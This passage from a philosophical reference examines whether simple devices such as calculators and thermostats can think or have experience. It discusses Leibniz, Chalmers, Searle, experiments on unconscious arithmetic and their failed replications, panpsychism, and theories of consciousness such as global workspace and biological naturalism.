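In the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, Leibniz argued that people have countless perceptions they never notice. His best-known example is the roar of the sea. You would not notice one of the waves if it broke alone, but he says you must have some perception of each wave to hear the roar, because a hundred thousand nothings can't make something.

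This doesn't quite follow. A bridge may collapse under forty lorries although no single lorry would have caused even a tiny collapse. Similarly, the waves might together cause a perception that none causes alone. Leibniz's better example is a person who lives beside a mill and stops noticing the noise. If the mill stops, he may realise he had been hearing it. But a critic can say he was conscious of the noise all along and just paid it no attention.

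Leibniz also applied the idea to arithmetic in a letter of 1712, where he described music as a hidden exercise in counting by a mind that doesn't know it is counting. He was thinking of the simple ratios between the vibrations of notes that sound well together, such as two to one for an octave. We now know that the ear and brain respond to these ratios, but a listener's pleasure in an octave may not involve counting, just as a swing doesn't count when it goes back and forth twice as often as a longer one.

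Leibniz also argued against the view that we must reflect on every thought. Each reflection would itself be a thought that we had to reflect on, and so on without end, so we would never get on to a new thought.

### Inference without awareness

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing depends on unconscious inferences. For example, a photograph of a crater often looks like a mound when it is turned upside down. The usual explanation is that the visual system takes light to come from above, so it treats a shape that is bright at the top as bulging outwards. The viewer doesn't notice making this assumption and can't easily make the mound go away by correcting it.

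Understanding a sentence also seems to involve following rules that most people can't state. In "After Anna phoned, she left", "she" may be Anna, but in "She left after Anna phoned", "she" must be someone else. English speakers know this at once, though few could explain why.

Searle denies that the crater and pronoun examples involve inferences. He compares them to a reflex: when you turn your head to the left, your eyes move to the right by just enough to keep the scene steady, and nobody thinks this requires working out the angle. He is entitled to this view if the connection principle is true, because nobody can bring the steps of these processes to consciousness. Without that principle, the case for calling them inferences is fairly strong. The visual system combines its assumption about light with other evidence, such as familiar shapes and visible lamps, and the result changes with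 that evidence, whereas the reflex is much less flexible.

*The biological function of consciousness* lists scientists who hold that choosing words, solving problems and adding numbers are all unconscious processes. If someone asks you for 8 + 5, you are conscious of the question and then of the answer, but you may have nothing to report about the step in between. This step is the part of the process that most resembles what a calculator does. But a critic could say that it counts as part of a thought only because you are conscious of the question and the answer.

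### How higher-order theory avoids a regress

Higher-order theory treats unconscious thought as a normal part of the mind. It holds that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the system does this by having a thought about the state.

Suppose a traveller thinks that her train leaves at six. According to Rosenthal, this thought can make her hurry even if it is not conscious. It is conscious if she also thinks that she is having it.

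Lloyd objected that this starts Leibniz's endless series. Chalmers replied that the second thought need not itself be conscious. It becomes conscious only if the traveller has a third thought about it, as she might when deliberately examining her own mind. Usually she has no third thought, so the series ends with the second. A regress would follow only if every thought had to be conscious and only a separate conscious thought could make it so. Descartes accepted the first condition but avoided the regress by rejecting the second, since he took awareness to belong to the thought itself.

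Higher-order theory therefore allows thinking without any experience, but it doesn't allow experience without some representation of oneself. The dog is a difficult case because, if it can't represent itself as seeing the ball, the theory implies that its seeing is not conscious. Rosenthal answers that the representation can be very crude, and that the dog needs little more than an ability to distinguish itself from other things. Chalmers finds it more natural to say that the theory describes reflecting on one's experience, and that a system could have experiences while thinking only about the world.

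A clear case of a person thinking something without being aware of it would make Rosenthal's theory easier to accept. Arithmetic is a good place to look for one, because a sum has a definite answer and experimenters can test whether someone has reached it.

### Sums that people cannot see

People sometimes add without meaning to. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* describes an experiment in which people saw a pair of digits, such as 4 + 3, then a single digit, and had to say whether that digit had been in the pair. They took longer to reject 7 than 9, apparently because they had added 4 and 3. But they could see the digits, so they were aware of the numbers they were adding.

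To test whether people can do arithmetic unconsciously, experimenters have to present a sum that people aren't aware of seeing. They often flash the sum between two patterns, but this works only if the flash is very brief. The psychologists Guido Hesselmann and Pieter Moors compare the available methods in *Definitely maybe* (2015). One of them, continuous flash suppression, can hide a sum for much longer. Experimenters show the sum to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, and the patterns dominate what the person is aware of.

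Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, used this method with students in Jerusalem. In one experiment they hid sums with three numbers, such as 9 − 3 − 4, for about two seconds behind rows of random letters that changed ten times a second. Half a second later a visible number appeared, and the student read it aloud. If she had unconsciously worked out that the answer was 2, she should be slightly quicker to say "two" than another number, an effect psychologists call priming.

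Of the 42 students, the team excluded 21 who did better than chance at guessing whether the first hidden digit was odd or even, and four more who reported some awareness of the sums. The remaining 17 were faster when the number was the answer to a hidden subtraction. The team estimated the advantage at about 15 milliseconds for someone whose guesses were exactly at chance. A second experiment, with shorter exposures and 30 students left after exclusions, gave an estimate of about 20 milliseconds.

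Hidden additions had no such effect in either experiment. This was odd, because the team's own pilot study had found that people solve additions faster than subtractions, in about 1.8 seconds against 2.2. The researchers suggested that the answers to the additions had already faded by the time the number appeared, but the shorter exposures had no effect either. They then hid easier additions, such as 8 + 7, and asked students to judge whether a visible equation, such as 9 + 6 = 15, was correct. Students made mistakes in 3.2% of trials when the two answers matched and in 4.4% when they didn't. From these results, Sklar and colleagues concluded that people can unconsciously solve sums that take several steps.

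### Doubts about the result

David Shanks argues in *Regressive research* that choosing which participants to keep after seeing their scores produces misleading results, and his main illustration is the experiment with the 17 students. Suppose that some students can faintly see the sums and would be right 58% of the time on a very long test. On a test with only 64 guesses, many of them would not score high enough to show that they were above chance, and the experimenters would count them as unaware.

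Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the original data in work published in 2018. They told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that the evidence was much weaker than they had expected. They could reproduce the published figures exactly. But some numbers take longer to say than others, and once they allowed for this, the data only slightly favoured an effect for subtraction. When they analysed addition and subtraction together, the data slightly favoured no effect and gave no good support to the claim that the two operations differed.

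They also looked for a pattern that usually appears when one number primes another. If a student has 2 in mind, she should respond faster to 3 than to 8, because 3 is closer. They found no such pattern. Finally, they used two methods to guess from each response time whether the visible number had been the answer to the hidden subtraction. One method was right 51% of the time and the other 53%.

That last result is less damaging than it might seem, since nobody would expect to detect an average difference of 15 milliseconds in a single response. But it does show that the comparison was unfair, because a student could guess correctly nearly 60% of the time on the awareness test and still count as unaware, while her response times might reveal even less about the sum than her guesses did. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that researchers can't infer unconscious processing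 just because an awareness test shows nothing and response times show a clear effect.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced conflicting results. A team led by Andrew Karpinski tested 94 people with the original materials and at first reported unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of the original finding. The team then found a mistake in how it had calculated the averages. According to Retraction Watch, the corrected data showed no unconscious arithmetic of either kind, and the paper was retracted. A revised paper, *A direct replication* (2018), again with 94 people, reported weak evidence of unconscious subtraction. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication, but the result is not much support for unconscious arithmetic because the effect was weak and did not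 appear in the earlier corrected analysis.

In a different experiment, published in 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people added two hidden digits, but only after a hidden instruction to do so. Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated it twice in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, the most careful recent test, with 126 people each time and three times as many trials as the original. In each trial, the word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds and two digits for 20, with patterns before and after to hide them. More than a second later, people saw a number or a letter and had to say which it was. If they had added a hidden 2 and 3, they should have been quicker to recognise 5 as a number.

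Tal and Mudrik found no sign that people had added the hidden digits, whichever word came first. In their first experiment, they adjusted the contrast for each person to make the hidden items as strong as possible without becoming visible. They also set a strict standard for unawareness, and had to test 269 people to find 126 whose results they could use. The data were about seven times as probable if the word made no difference to adding as if it did. The second experiment followed the original more closely, but hid the items less well, which should have made adding easier. In trials where people said they had seen nothing, they still picked the right word 58% of the time. Even so, they showed no sign of having added the digits.

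These results don't directly contradict the findings about subtraction, because the method of hiding was different and all the sums were additions. Tal and Mudrik conclude only that people may be unable to add unconsciously or to follow invisible instructions, or both, at least with this method. Other findings with flash suppression also conflict, and Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, call the overall picture "strikingly heterogeneous".

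Nobody has yet produced good, repeatable evidence that people can do a sum they are not aware of seeing. There is more evidence that people take in the meaning of a single hidden digit. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes experiments in which people were faster to judge whether a visible number was above or below 5 when a hidden number was on the same side of 5. The criticism by Zerweck and colleagues applies to this evidence too.

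Some researchers expect better evidence. Ran Hassin, the senior member of the Jerusalem team, argues that conscious processes can handle so little at once that unconscious ones probably share all their basic abilities. Goldstein and Hassin (2017) welcomed the "definitely maybe" of Hesselmann and Moors as an improvement on a flat no. Hassin's argument is a reason to look for unconscious arithmetic, but it doesn't show that it happens.

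The failures also don't show that all thinking is conscious. A digit that appears for a fiftieth of a second is a very weak signal that may fade before the brain can use it. This is quite unlike hearing "8 + 5" and finding that the answer comes to mind.

### From unconscious thoughts to unconscious thinkers

Even if someone proved that people can subtract without awareness, every person in the experiment would still be awake, looking at a screen and conscious of a great deal. The result would show that a conscious being can have an unconscious thought, but not that a thing with no consciousness at all can think. Similarly, a banknote locked in a safe is money although nobody is spending it, but it doesn't follow that money could exist in a world where nobody ever spent any.

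The experiment supports a conclusion about the calculator only if we also assume that what makes a process thinking does not depend on its owner ever being conscious. It might depend on the steps the process follows, for example, or on its effects on behaviour.

One way to argue for this premise is to imagine a woman who subtracts unconsciously and then suffers an injury that leaves her permanently unconscious, while the same process continues in the same part of her brain. It would be strange to say that the process is no longer subtraction when nothing about it has changed. Searle could agree that it is still mental, because her kind of brain produces conscious thoughts when undamaged. He would add that a calculator doesn't produce conscious thoughts even when it is undamaged.

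In their debate about Cal, Hauser accepted the premise and Rapaport leaned towards it. Rosenthal is committed to something close to it, since he holds that a thought has its content whether or not it is conscious. Leibniz believed that the simplest things in nature have perceptions they are never aware of, but he didn't count such perceptions as thinking, and he denied that a machine as a whole could perceive. Descartes, Searle, Strawson, and Horgan and Tienson reject the premise because they hold that thought depends in some way on consciousness.

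People who accept that there can be thinking without self-awareness may still disagree about calculators. Hauser believes that following the right procedure is enough for thinking, which would mean that a calculator thinks whether or not it has any experience. Rosenthal assumes that a thought must also be about something. On that view, a calculator's states would have to be about numbers to count even as unconscious thoughts, and Dretske and Searle deny that they are about numbers.

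## The argument that a simple device may have some experience

Hauser believes that a calculator thinks but doesn't claim that it is conscious. David Chalmers takes seriously the opposite possibility, that a simple device such as a thermostat has some experience but no thoughts. He says that a thermostat isn't at all intelligent or aware of itself, and he wouldn't claim that it can think. But he argues that nobody has given a good reason to be sure that it has no experience.

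### From a small network to a thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed that a small neural network, made of simple connected units, could serve as a model of consciousness. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers suggests that if five units are enough for such a model, we should be able to learn something from one unit too. A one-unit network is much like a thermostat, since both take an input, transform it in a simple way and produce an output.

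Chalmers then looks for a feature that something must have in order to have experience:

1. It can't be the ability to report experiences and probably isn't the ability to reflect on them, since he thinks a dog can have experiences without either.
2. It can't be complexity as such. Living things have to be complex because adapting and reproducing require it. If experience also requires complexity, it must be because of something that the complexity makes possible, and we should look for that instead.
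3. What seems to matter in human colour vision, for example, is that the brain tells things apart and makes the result available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does this too, because it distinguishes cold from warm and switches the heating accordingly.

He also imagines a creature so badly injured that it can distinguish only hot from cold. It would still feel something, though it makes only the same distinction as a thermostat. This shows that an experience can be very simple, but the creature presumably still has much of its brain, and even a simple experience may require a system that complex.

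In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers adds an argument that starts with people and moves down through dogs, mice, lizards, fish and slugs. If experience stops somewhere, then either it vanishes suddenly while still fairly rich, or it fades faster than perception does. In the second case, some animals would tell many things apart but experience few of them. Chalmers finds it at least as plausible that perception and experience shrink together, so that something like a thermostat has the simplest experience.

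He also thinks it would be odd if adding one part to a system with no experience gave it some. But nature does have sharp thresholds. Adding a little uranium to a lump just below the critical mass lets it sustain a chain reaction. Physicists can explain why that threshold lies where it does, but nobody can yet explain why a threshold for experience would lie at a particular point.

### Information with two aspects

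The book also proposes a principle that would connect experience with physical processes. The principle uses "information" in a technical sense that Chalmers adapts from the mathematician Claude Shannon. In this sense, a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, whether or not it is about anything.

A light switch can be in countless positions, but most of the differences between them don't affect the lamp. The lamp stays on until the switch is about a third of the way down, and then it goes off. If we count only the differences that affect the lamp, the switch has two states. Chalmers describes this with Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference".

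Experiences also differ from one another in an orderly way. Colours as we see them vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so they form a space with three dimensions. The visual system also analyses light along three dimensions. Chalmers therefore finds the same structure in the brain and in experience, and he suggests that this match is a basic law of nature. Under his double-aspect principle, at least some information has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

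Chalmers supports the principle by considering why people say that they are conscious. Suppose that a system can tell red from green but has no access to the wavelengths or nerve cells involved. If asked how the two differ, it can only answer that they just look different, and people can say little more. If information explains why we talk about our experiences in this way, he thinks it may also give rise to the experiences. But this reasoning doesn't extend easily to a thermostat, which makes no judgements about its own states that would need explaining.

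If all information has an experiential aspect, then a thermostat with three states (heating, cooling and doing nothing) has three different experiences. Chalmers compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but says that even these are far too rich. We probably can't imagine the thermostat's experiences at all.

### How much Chalmers claims

In his commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers says only that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he calls the double-aspect principle "extremely speculative", and in the book he says the key to a theory of consciousness probably lies elsewhere.

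He also leaves open whether the principle covers all information. It might apply only to information available for controlling a whole system, or only to information that a system amplifies into large effects. He guesses that thermostats might qualify even under such a restriction.

Chalmers also does not think that any of this explains why there is experience at all. Lloyd had conceded that NETtalk feels nothing and is only a model of consciousness. Chalmers replies that it is harder to believe NETtalk is a model of consciousness than to believe it is conscious, because a model ought to explain what it models. A diagram of NETtalk, or of a network with a billion more units, may show how the network tells one sound from another, but not why doing so should feel like anything.

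Chalmers thinks that finding no place for experience inside a thermostat isn't evidence that it has none, because you wouldn't find such a place in a brain either. That seems right. But each of us has one other source of evidence about brains, since we have one and are conscious, and nobody has similar evidence about thermostats.

### Whether a calculator qualifies

A calculator makes many more distinctions than a thermostat. Shannon measured information in bits, and one of *n* possible states carries log₂ *n* bits. A thermostat with three states carries about 1.6 bits. An eight-digit display can show a hundred million whole numbers, so it carries about 26.6 bits.

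The distinctions depend on which part of the machine we look at. The three-column adder described at the start of this reference accepts 64 pairs of numbers but produces only 15 sums, from 0 to 14. It shows 5 for 2 + 3, for 1 + 4 and for four other pairs, so the display does not distinguish between them. If only the display counts, all six pairs are the same information state, and any experience that went with them would be the same too.

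That experience wouldn't be about the number five, because information in Chalmers's sense needn't be about anything. His view therefore avoids the problem of the two engineers who read the same voltages as different numbers and so disagree about which sum the circuit does. They still agree about which voltages differ and what each difference causes.

A calculator's distinctions control much less than a thermostat's. The code for "plus" determines which operation comes next, and the result determines which segments light up, but neither affects anything outside the machine, whereas a thermostat's states affect the room. Chalmers's argument began with information that guides a system's behaviour, and by that standard the calculator is a weaker candidate for experience than the thermostat. It is also weaker if experience requires amplification, since a thermostat's small signal can start a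 boiler.

If all information has an experiential aspect, a calculator might have more varied experience than a thermostat because it has more states. But Chalmers says that a compact-disc player would have at most a "flat" structure of bits, nothing like a mind, and a calculator's registers seem no more like one.

The unrestricted principle also makes it hard to say which part of the calculator would have the experience. The scanning unit, the display, each register and each gate of the adder all carry information. Chalmers worries about the same problem in the brain, where slightly different ways of tracing causes and effects pick out slightly different information. He finds it harder to accept that his head contains many closely related sets of experiences than that a thermostat has a few simple ones.

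### Particles and the things they make up

The argument that a thermostat has some experience relies on what the thermostat does. Panpsychists instead hold that mentality is a fundamental feature of nature and exists everywhere in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*. They want to avoid dualism, which treats mind and matter as different kinds of thing and has trouble explaining how they affect each other. They also want to avoid having to explain how experience could arise from matter that has none.

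Chalmers develops one argument for this view from ideas of Bertrand Russell. Physicists describe an electron's charge by its effects, such as repelling other electrons, but this doesn't tell us what charge is in itself. Experience is the one thing whose inner nature we seem to know directly. If the inner nature of charge were some very simple kind of experience, we would know both what charge is and where experience fits in the physical world. Chalmers adds that other fundamental properties occur throughout the universe, so it would be strange if experience appeared only late in the universe's history and in a few complicated things.

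The argument is attractive because it solves two problems, but it doesn't show that the solution is true. Charge might have an inner nature unlike anything we know. Chalmers himself considers the possibility that particles have only a simpler property from which experience can be built.

Even if every electron in a calculator has experience, it doesn't follow that the calculator does. William James illustrated this point in the nineteenth century with twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. However closely they stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. In the same way, a calculator could contain many tiny subjects of experience without being one itself.

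Philosophers call this the combination problem. PhilPapers' *The combination problem for panpsychism* describes it as the problem of how fundamental conscious minds combine to form another mind, especially our own, and calls it the most pressing problem for panpsychists. Panpsychists can't simply say that a collection of conscious subjects is never itself a subject, since a brain is also a collection of particles. They need to identify something that unites the particles in a person but is missing in a pile of sand.

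Chalmers suggests that the experiences of particles might combine according to the information the particles carry together, rather than where they are. A brain might then have a single rich experience. Whether a calculator had one would again depend on which kinds of information count, even if its particles had experiences. He also suggests that new experiences could arise from simple ones through extra laws of nature, although this would lose much of the simplicity that made panpsychism appealing.

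*Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, a blog post, argues that if consciousness is as basic as mass, panpsychists should accept that it combines without restriction. If a person is conscious because she consists of conscious matter, then so are a table and all the air in a room. On this view a calculator is conscious, but a smashed calculator would be equally conscious in the same sense.

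Panpsychism gives no more reason to think that a calculator has experience than that other things do, because its argument is about what matter is like, and a calculator contains much the same kinds of particles as other things. To show that the calculator itself has experience because it calculates, a panpsychist would need another argument, such as the one about information.

### Searle's review

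Searle reviewed Chalmers's book in The New York Review of Books in March 1997. He called panpsychism absurd and thought it followed from Chalmers's view of information. He said conscious thermostats are logically possible but out of the question for anyone who takes biology seriously. In his view, brains cause consciousness by particular processes that scientists only partly understand, and anything else that causes it must have at least the same power to do so. Similarly, a diesel engine that replaces a car's petrol engine must be about as powerful for the car to go as fast. Searle thought the thermostat on his wall had too little structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

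In a letter that The New York Review of Books published that May, Chalmers replied that Searle's requirement is true but trivial, because it amounts to saying that whatever causes consciousness must be able to cause consciousness. A mechanic can measure an engine's power before putting it in a car, but nobody can measure a device's power to cause consciousness without already knowing whether it is conscious. Chalmers also objected that Searle had assumed that a thermostat has too little structure, which was the point in dispute.

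Searle answered that we do know something about the structure required. A general anaesthetic or a blow to the head makes a person unconscious by interfering with processes in the brain, and the person wakes up when some of those processes start again. Thermostats, rocks and electrons, he argued, have nothing like these processes. In a further reply on his website, Chalmers accepted that the only things we know to be conscious have nervous systems of a certain kind. He said this might be a reason to be agnostic about other things, but not to deny that they are conscious.

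An agnostic needn't think both answers equally likely. The effects of anaesthetics are some evidence that experience depends on something that nerve cells do and thermostats don't. This evidence is limited, because we test for consciousness mainly by asking people questions and watching how they behave, and these tests wouldn't detect a faint experience in a thermostat if it had one.

Searle also objected that "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object. His own was a strip of two metals, others use mercury, and you could pay someone to watch a thermometer and turn the furnace on and off. Thermostats therefore have no common mechanism that could cause consciousness in all of them.

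Chalmers thinks that what a system is made of doesn't affect its experience as long as its organisation is the same. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he imagines fitting a person's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job as one of its neural circuits, and a switch to change between them. If the change of material turned her experience of red into one of blue, someone could flip the switch back and forth and she would behave as if nothing had happened, because the parts of her brain would still affect each other in the same way. Chalmers finds it implausible that she wouldn't notice such a large change. Searle objects that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove, that noticing a change inwardly always goes with the outward signs of noticing it.

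Even if Chalmers is right about the switch, his argument gives little support to the idea that a thermostat has experience. It would show that a silicon copy of a brain's organisation is conscious, but a thermostat doesn't have that organisation.

Searle and Chalmers also disagreed about what Chalmers had said. Searle was astonished that Chalmers could write a section called "What is it like to be a thermostat?" and still describe himself as agnostic. Chalmers replied that the section explores only the version of his principle on which all information has an experiential aspect. He said he had also discussed a restricted version and stayed neutral between the two. The book supports his account, although he argues in it at length that the unrestricted version is reasonable.

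### Whether the information exists only for users

In the same exchange, Searle argued that information can't cause consciousness because it exists only for observers. A tree's rings are information about its age only to someone who can interpret them, and a device is a thermostat only to someone who can use it as one. If we leave observers out, he said, everything contains some information and the word becomes meaningless.

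Chalmers answered that everything also has mass, and "mass" isn't an empty word. Physicists explain the sun's strong gravity by its particular, very large mass. A theory of consciousness would likewise refer to a system's particular organisation, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

This is a good answer for information in Chalmers's sense, since a calculator's causal structure doesn't depend on its users. Observers choose which chain of causes to examine, but all the chains exist regardless. Because they all exist, Chalmers has many overlapping candidates for experience in a single machine.

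In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette puts the objection differently, directing it at both Chalmers and integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ. He points out that you could replace a thermostat's temperature sensor with a random number generator, and the rest of the device would work the same way. Only someone outside the thermostat can connect its states with temperature, so it can't be conscious of temperature.

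That seems correct, but a thermostat could still have an experience that wasn't of temperature. One of Brette's readers compares this to passing a current through the visual part of a person's brain. She may see a flash although there is no light, so she has an experience without its usual connection to the world.

Brette also argues that nothing can have experience while its state stays fixed. In his example, from the television series *Bewitched*, a witch twitches her nose and everybody else freezes until she does it again. They notice nothing, and he thinks they experience nothing while frozen. Chalmers doesn't know whether a thermostat in a constant state could have experience, though he has some sympathy with the idea that experience requires activity. If it does, a calculator that is switched off has no experience. One that is on but idle might still meet that requirement, because its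 clock keeps running and it keeps checking the keys.

### Whether the criteria are too weak

A critic can accept every step of Chalmers's argument except the last and conclude instead that if a thermostat meets our best criteria for experience, the criteria must be missing something. Critics make the same objection to scientific theories of consciousness that a network of a few units can satisfy. Chalmers partly agrees, saying that Lloyd's reasoning contains either a deep insight or a terrible mistake, and he suspects that there is some truth in both descriptions.

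One weakness is that he considers each requirement separately. He may be right that something can have experience without reporting it, or without thinking about it. But it doesn't follow that something can have experience without any of the abilities that people have and thermostats lack.

People also make many distinctions that guide their bodies but involve no experience. For example, the brain stem of a patient under deep anaesthetic can detect a fall in her blood pressure and make her heart beat faster, which is very similar to what a thermostat does.

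In the book, Chalmers suggests that such cases might involve experience that belongs to a smaller system in the brain and not to the person. The patient couldn't report that experience when she woke up, any more than she could report the surgeon's, and nothing about her case rules it out. But if every apparent example of discrimination without experience might have a hidden subject, no example could count against the view. The patient's brain stem then doesn't support the claim that a thermostat has experience either.

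Chalmers asks anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy to name the ingredient it lacks. This asks too much, because people can have good evidence that something is missing before they know what it is. Ships' surgeons knew that lemons cured scurvy long before anyone identified vitamin C, so they could tell that the sailors' usual food lacked something. The thermostat case differs because the surgeons could see that the sailors were ill, while nobody can observe that a thermostat feels nothing.

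## The argument that simple machines have no experience

Chalmers asked anyone who finds a conscious thermostat absurd to say what the thermostat lacks. Philosophers and scientists have given answers including a soul, a way of sharing information across the whole system, feedback between stages of perception, and a living body. A calculator has at most a trace of these. Each answer is a reason to deny that a calculator experiences anything, provided that the missing feature is necessary for experience.

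### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* of 1714, Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. He enlarges it, keeping its proportions, until someone can walk into it like a mill. She finds only parts that push one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

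A visitor inside an enlarged calculator could watch the adder carry a 1 from the twos column to the fours column. She would then know exactly why the display showed 5, but she would have seen nothing to suggest that the machine had felt anything.

A visitor to an enlarged brain would also find nothing that explains experience, since she would see only cells releasing chemicals onto other cells. Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, remarks that no instrument can show us nerve fibres producing an experience, and that experiences don't come out of a brain as cornflakes come out of a factory. Leibniz would have agreed, because he meant his argument to cover all matter. Anyone who uses the mill to show that calculators feel nothing must therefore either say the same of brains or hold, as Leibniz did, that a person has something besides a brain.

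Leibniz had a way to treat people and calculators differently. He believed that one dominant simple substance, the soul, unites a living body, and that nothing similar unites a machine that people build. He also thought that every part of a living body is itself a machine, however far you divide it, whereas a tooth on a brass wheel has parts that are just brass. Biologists have since found that the small enough parts of a cell are just molecules. The distinction therefore depends on the soul, which Leibniz had to argue for separately, because a visitor walking through a brain enlarged to the size of a mill wouldn't see a soul there either.

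Another weakness of the argument is that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. In an enlarged drop of water, the visitor would see molecules sliding past one another. No single molecule is liquid, but the drop is, and the molecules explain why. Leibniz could answer that someone who knew how the molecules moved could work out that the water would pour, but couldn't work out what coffee tastes like from the movements of a brain's parts. Nobody can do that now, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever will. But brains do have experience, so Chalmers didn't treat the failure to find a place for experience inside a thermostat as evidence that it has none.

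A related argument seems to count especially against calculators. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites Leibniz for the worry that if a system's physical workings fully predict its behaviour, there is nothing left for consciousness to explain. Engineers can predict everything a calculator does, but nobody can do this for a brain. That difference may only reflect how little we know about brains. If scientists could predict every word a person said from the state of their nerve cells, the person's toothache would still hurt. Wilson similarly argues that even a perfect mechanical explanation of her own behaviour wouldn't show that she was unconscious.

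### Global workspaces and feedback

To find out what experience requires, scientists usually compare what a person's brain does when she sees something with what it does when she misses it. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) describes an experiment in which an arrow appears very briefly before a second arrow hides it. People don't see the first arrow, but they respond faster to the second when both point the same way. The brain has therefore processed the first arrow without the person experiencing it, and a theory of consciousness should explain what would have been different if she had seen it.

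Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is one explanation of consciousness. The brain's many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or understanding speech, work largely outside awareness. They compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little at once. In the neural version that Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, the winning signal suddenly grows much stronger, which they call ignition, and the workspace broadcasts it to the other processors. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting. For example, a woman at a party may ignore a conversation behind her until somebody mentions her name. She can then turn round, answer, remember what she heard and wonder who was talking about her.

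The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that experience begins with feedback in the brain and doesn't need a broadcast. In his recurrent processing theory, signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. On his account, the first arrow's signals complete the forward sweep, but the second arrow interrupts the feedback. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two theories may describe parts of one process, in which the competition runs through feedback and the winner enters the workspace.

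| What the theories require | Woman who hears her name | Calculator adding 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised processors | Areas for speech, faces, movement and so on | Scanning unit, adder and display decoder |
| Competition for access | Her name displaces the book | None, since key presses and the clock determine what each register receives |
| Ignition | A weak signal sets off activity across much of the brain | Each circuit switches to high or low, but no signal spreads through the machine |
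| Broadcast | She can turn, answer and remember | The result goes to the display decoder, and to the adder if the user continues |
| Feedback | Later areas change how earlier ones treat the sound | The latches have it, but the adder doesn't |

The clearest difference is in the second row. A calculator's parts have separate jobs, but they never compete. The register that feeds the display is a little like a workspace, because more than one part can use the number in it. However, the decoder only turns that number into a pattern of segments, and the adder only adds to it when the user presses the right keys.

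It is harder to argue that a calculator has no feedback. The adder itself has none, because carries move only to the left, so the fours column cannot affect the ones column. But each latch in a register has a feedback loop, and a machine that multiplies by repeated addition sends each total back through the adder. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory could say that this is the wrong kind of feedback. When you hear a mumbled word, the rest of the sentence can change what you hear, whereas a latch only stores its digit. That distinction is sensible, but it adds a condition to the theory's requirement of feedback and leaves open what other conditions are needed.

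Higher-order theory excludes the calculator more simply, because no state of the machine represents it as being in any other state.

The experiments support these theories, but only as accounts of what distinguishes a seen arrow from an unseen one in a person who is awake. They can't show that a very different system, such as a calculator, would need the same mechanism to have experience.

### Living things

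A calculator isn't alive, and some philosophers and scientists think this matters more than how it handles information. Wilson argues that consciousness belongs to animals that move and protect themselves. A turtle on its back struggles to turn over, and a crab protects an injured leg. A stroke patient who is unaware of everything on her left may leave half her dinner or step in front of a car. Wilson infers from such cases that feelings help an animal keep track of its body and of what is good or bad for it. She thinks corals are unlikely to feel pain because they can't move away from harm. If experience evolved because it helped animals survive, most things that didn't evolve probably don't have it.

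Wilson also considers the difficulty that a trait can be useful to animals even if evolution didn't create it. Weight keeps animals on the ground, but everything with mass has weight, and evolution only adjusted how much of it each species has. She admits that we can't be sure experience is different. A panpsychist could accept everything she says about turtles and add that evolution shaped a simple kind of experience that matter already had.

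Wilson replies to Chalmers that if her own behaviour were no more flexible than a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. She thinks denying consciousness to a thermostat is as reasonable as denying it to a corpse. This is a fair judgement about evidence, but flexible behaviour can't be a requirement for consciousness, since Wilson accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, are conscious.

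Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, developed a view called biological naturalism in work from 2025 and 2026. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes it as giving special weight to how living systems are organised. Seth thinks that a brain's basic job is to keep its body alive by predicting and controlling the body's internal state, and that emotions and the feeling of being a body come from those predictions. The connection with life extends to metabolism, because every cell has to keep rebuilding itself or die. A calculator's sums have no such connection with its materials, since brass wheels could do the same sums.

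Seth is also among the researchers who wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They list six biological signs of consciousness:

- The system's continued existence is precarious.
- It regulates its internal condition.
- It makes inferences about its body from internal signals.
- Some conditions feel good or bad to it.
- It acts through a body.
- It senses its own physical state.

They also discuss the philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis", on which the right processes count only if they occur in biological material.

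Unlike an animal, a calculator does nothing to keep itself in existence. It doesn't act to replace its battery when the charge runs down, and it works as before once somebody puts in a new one. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room rather than its own condition, and it may be undamaged even if the heating fails and the pipes freeze. This difference between machines and animals doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them, so it is a better starting point than the meanings of a calculator's symbols.

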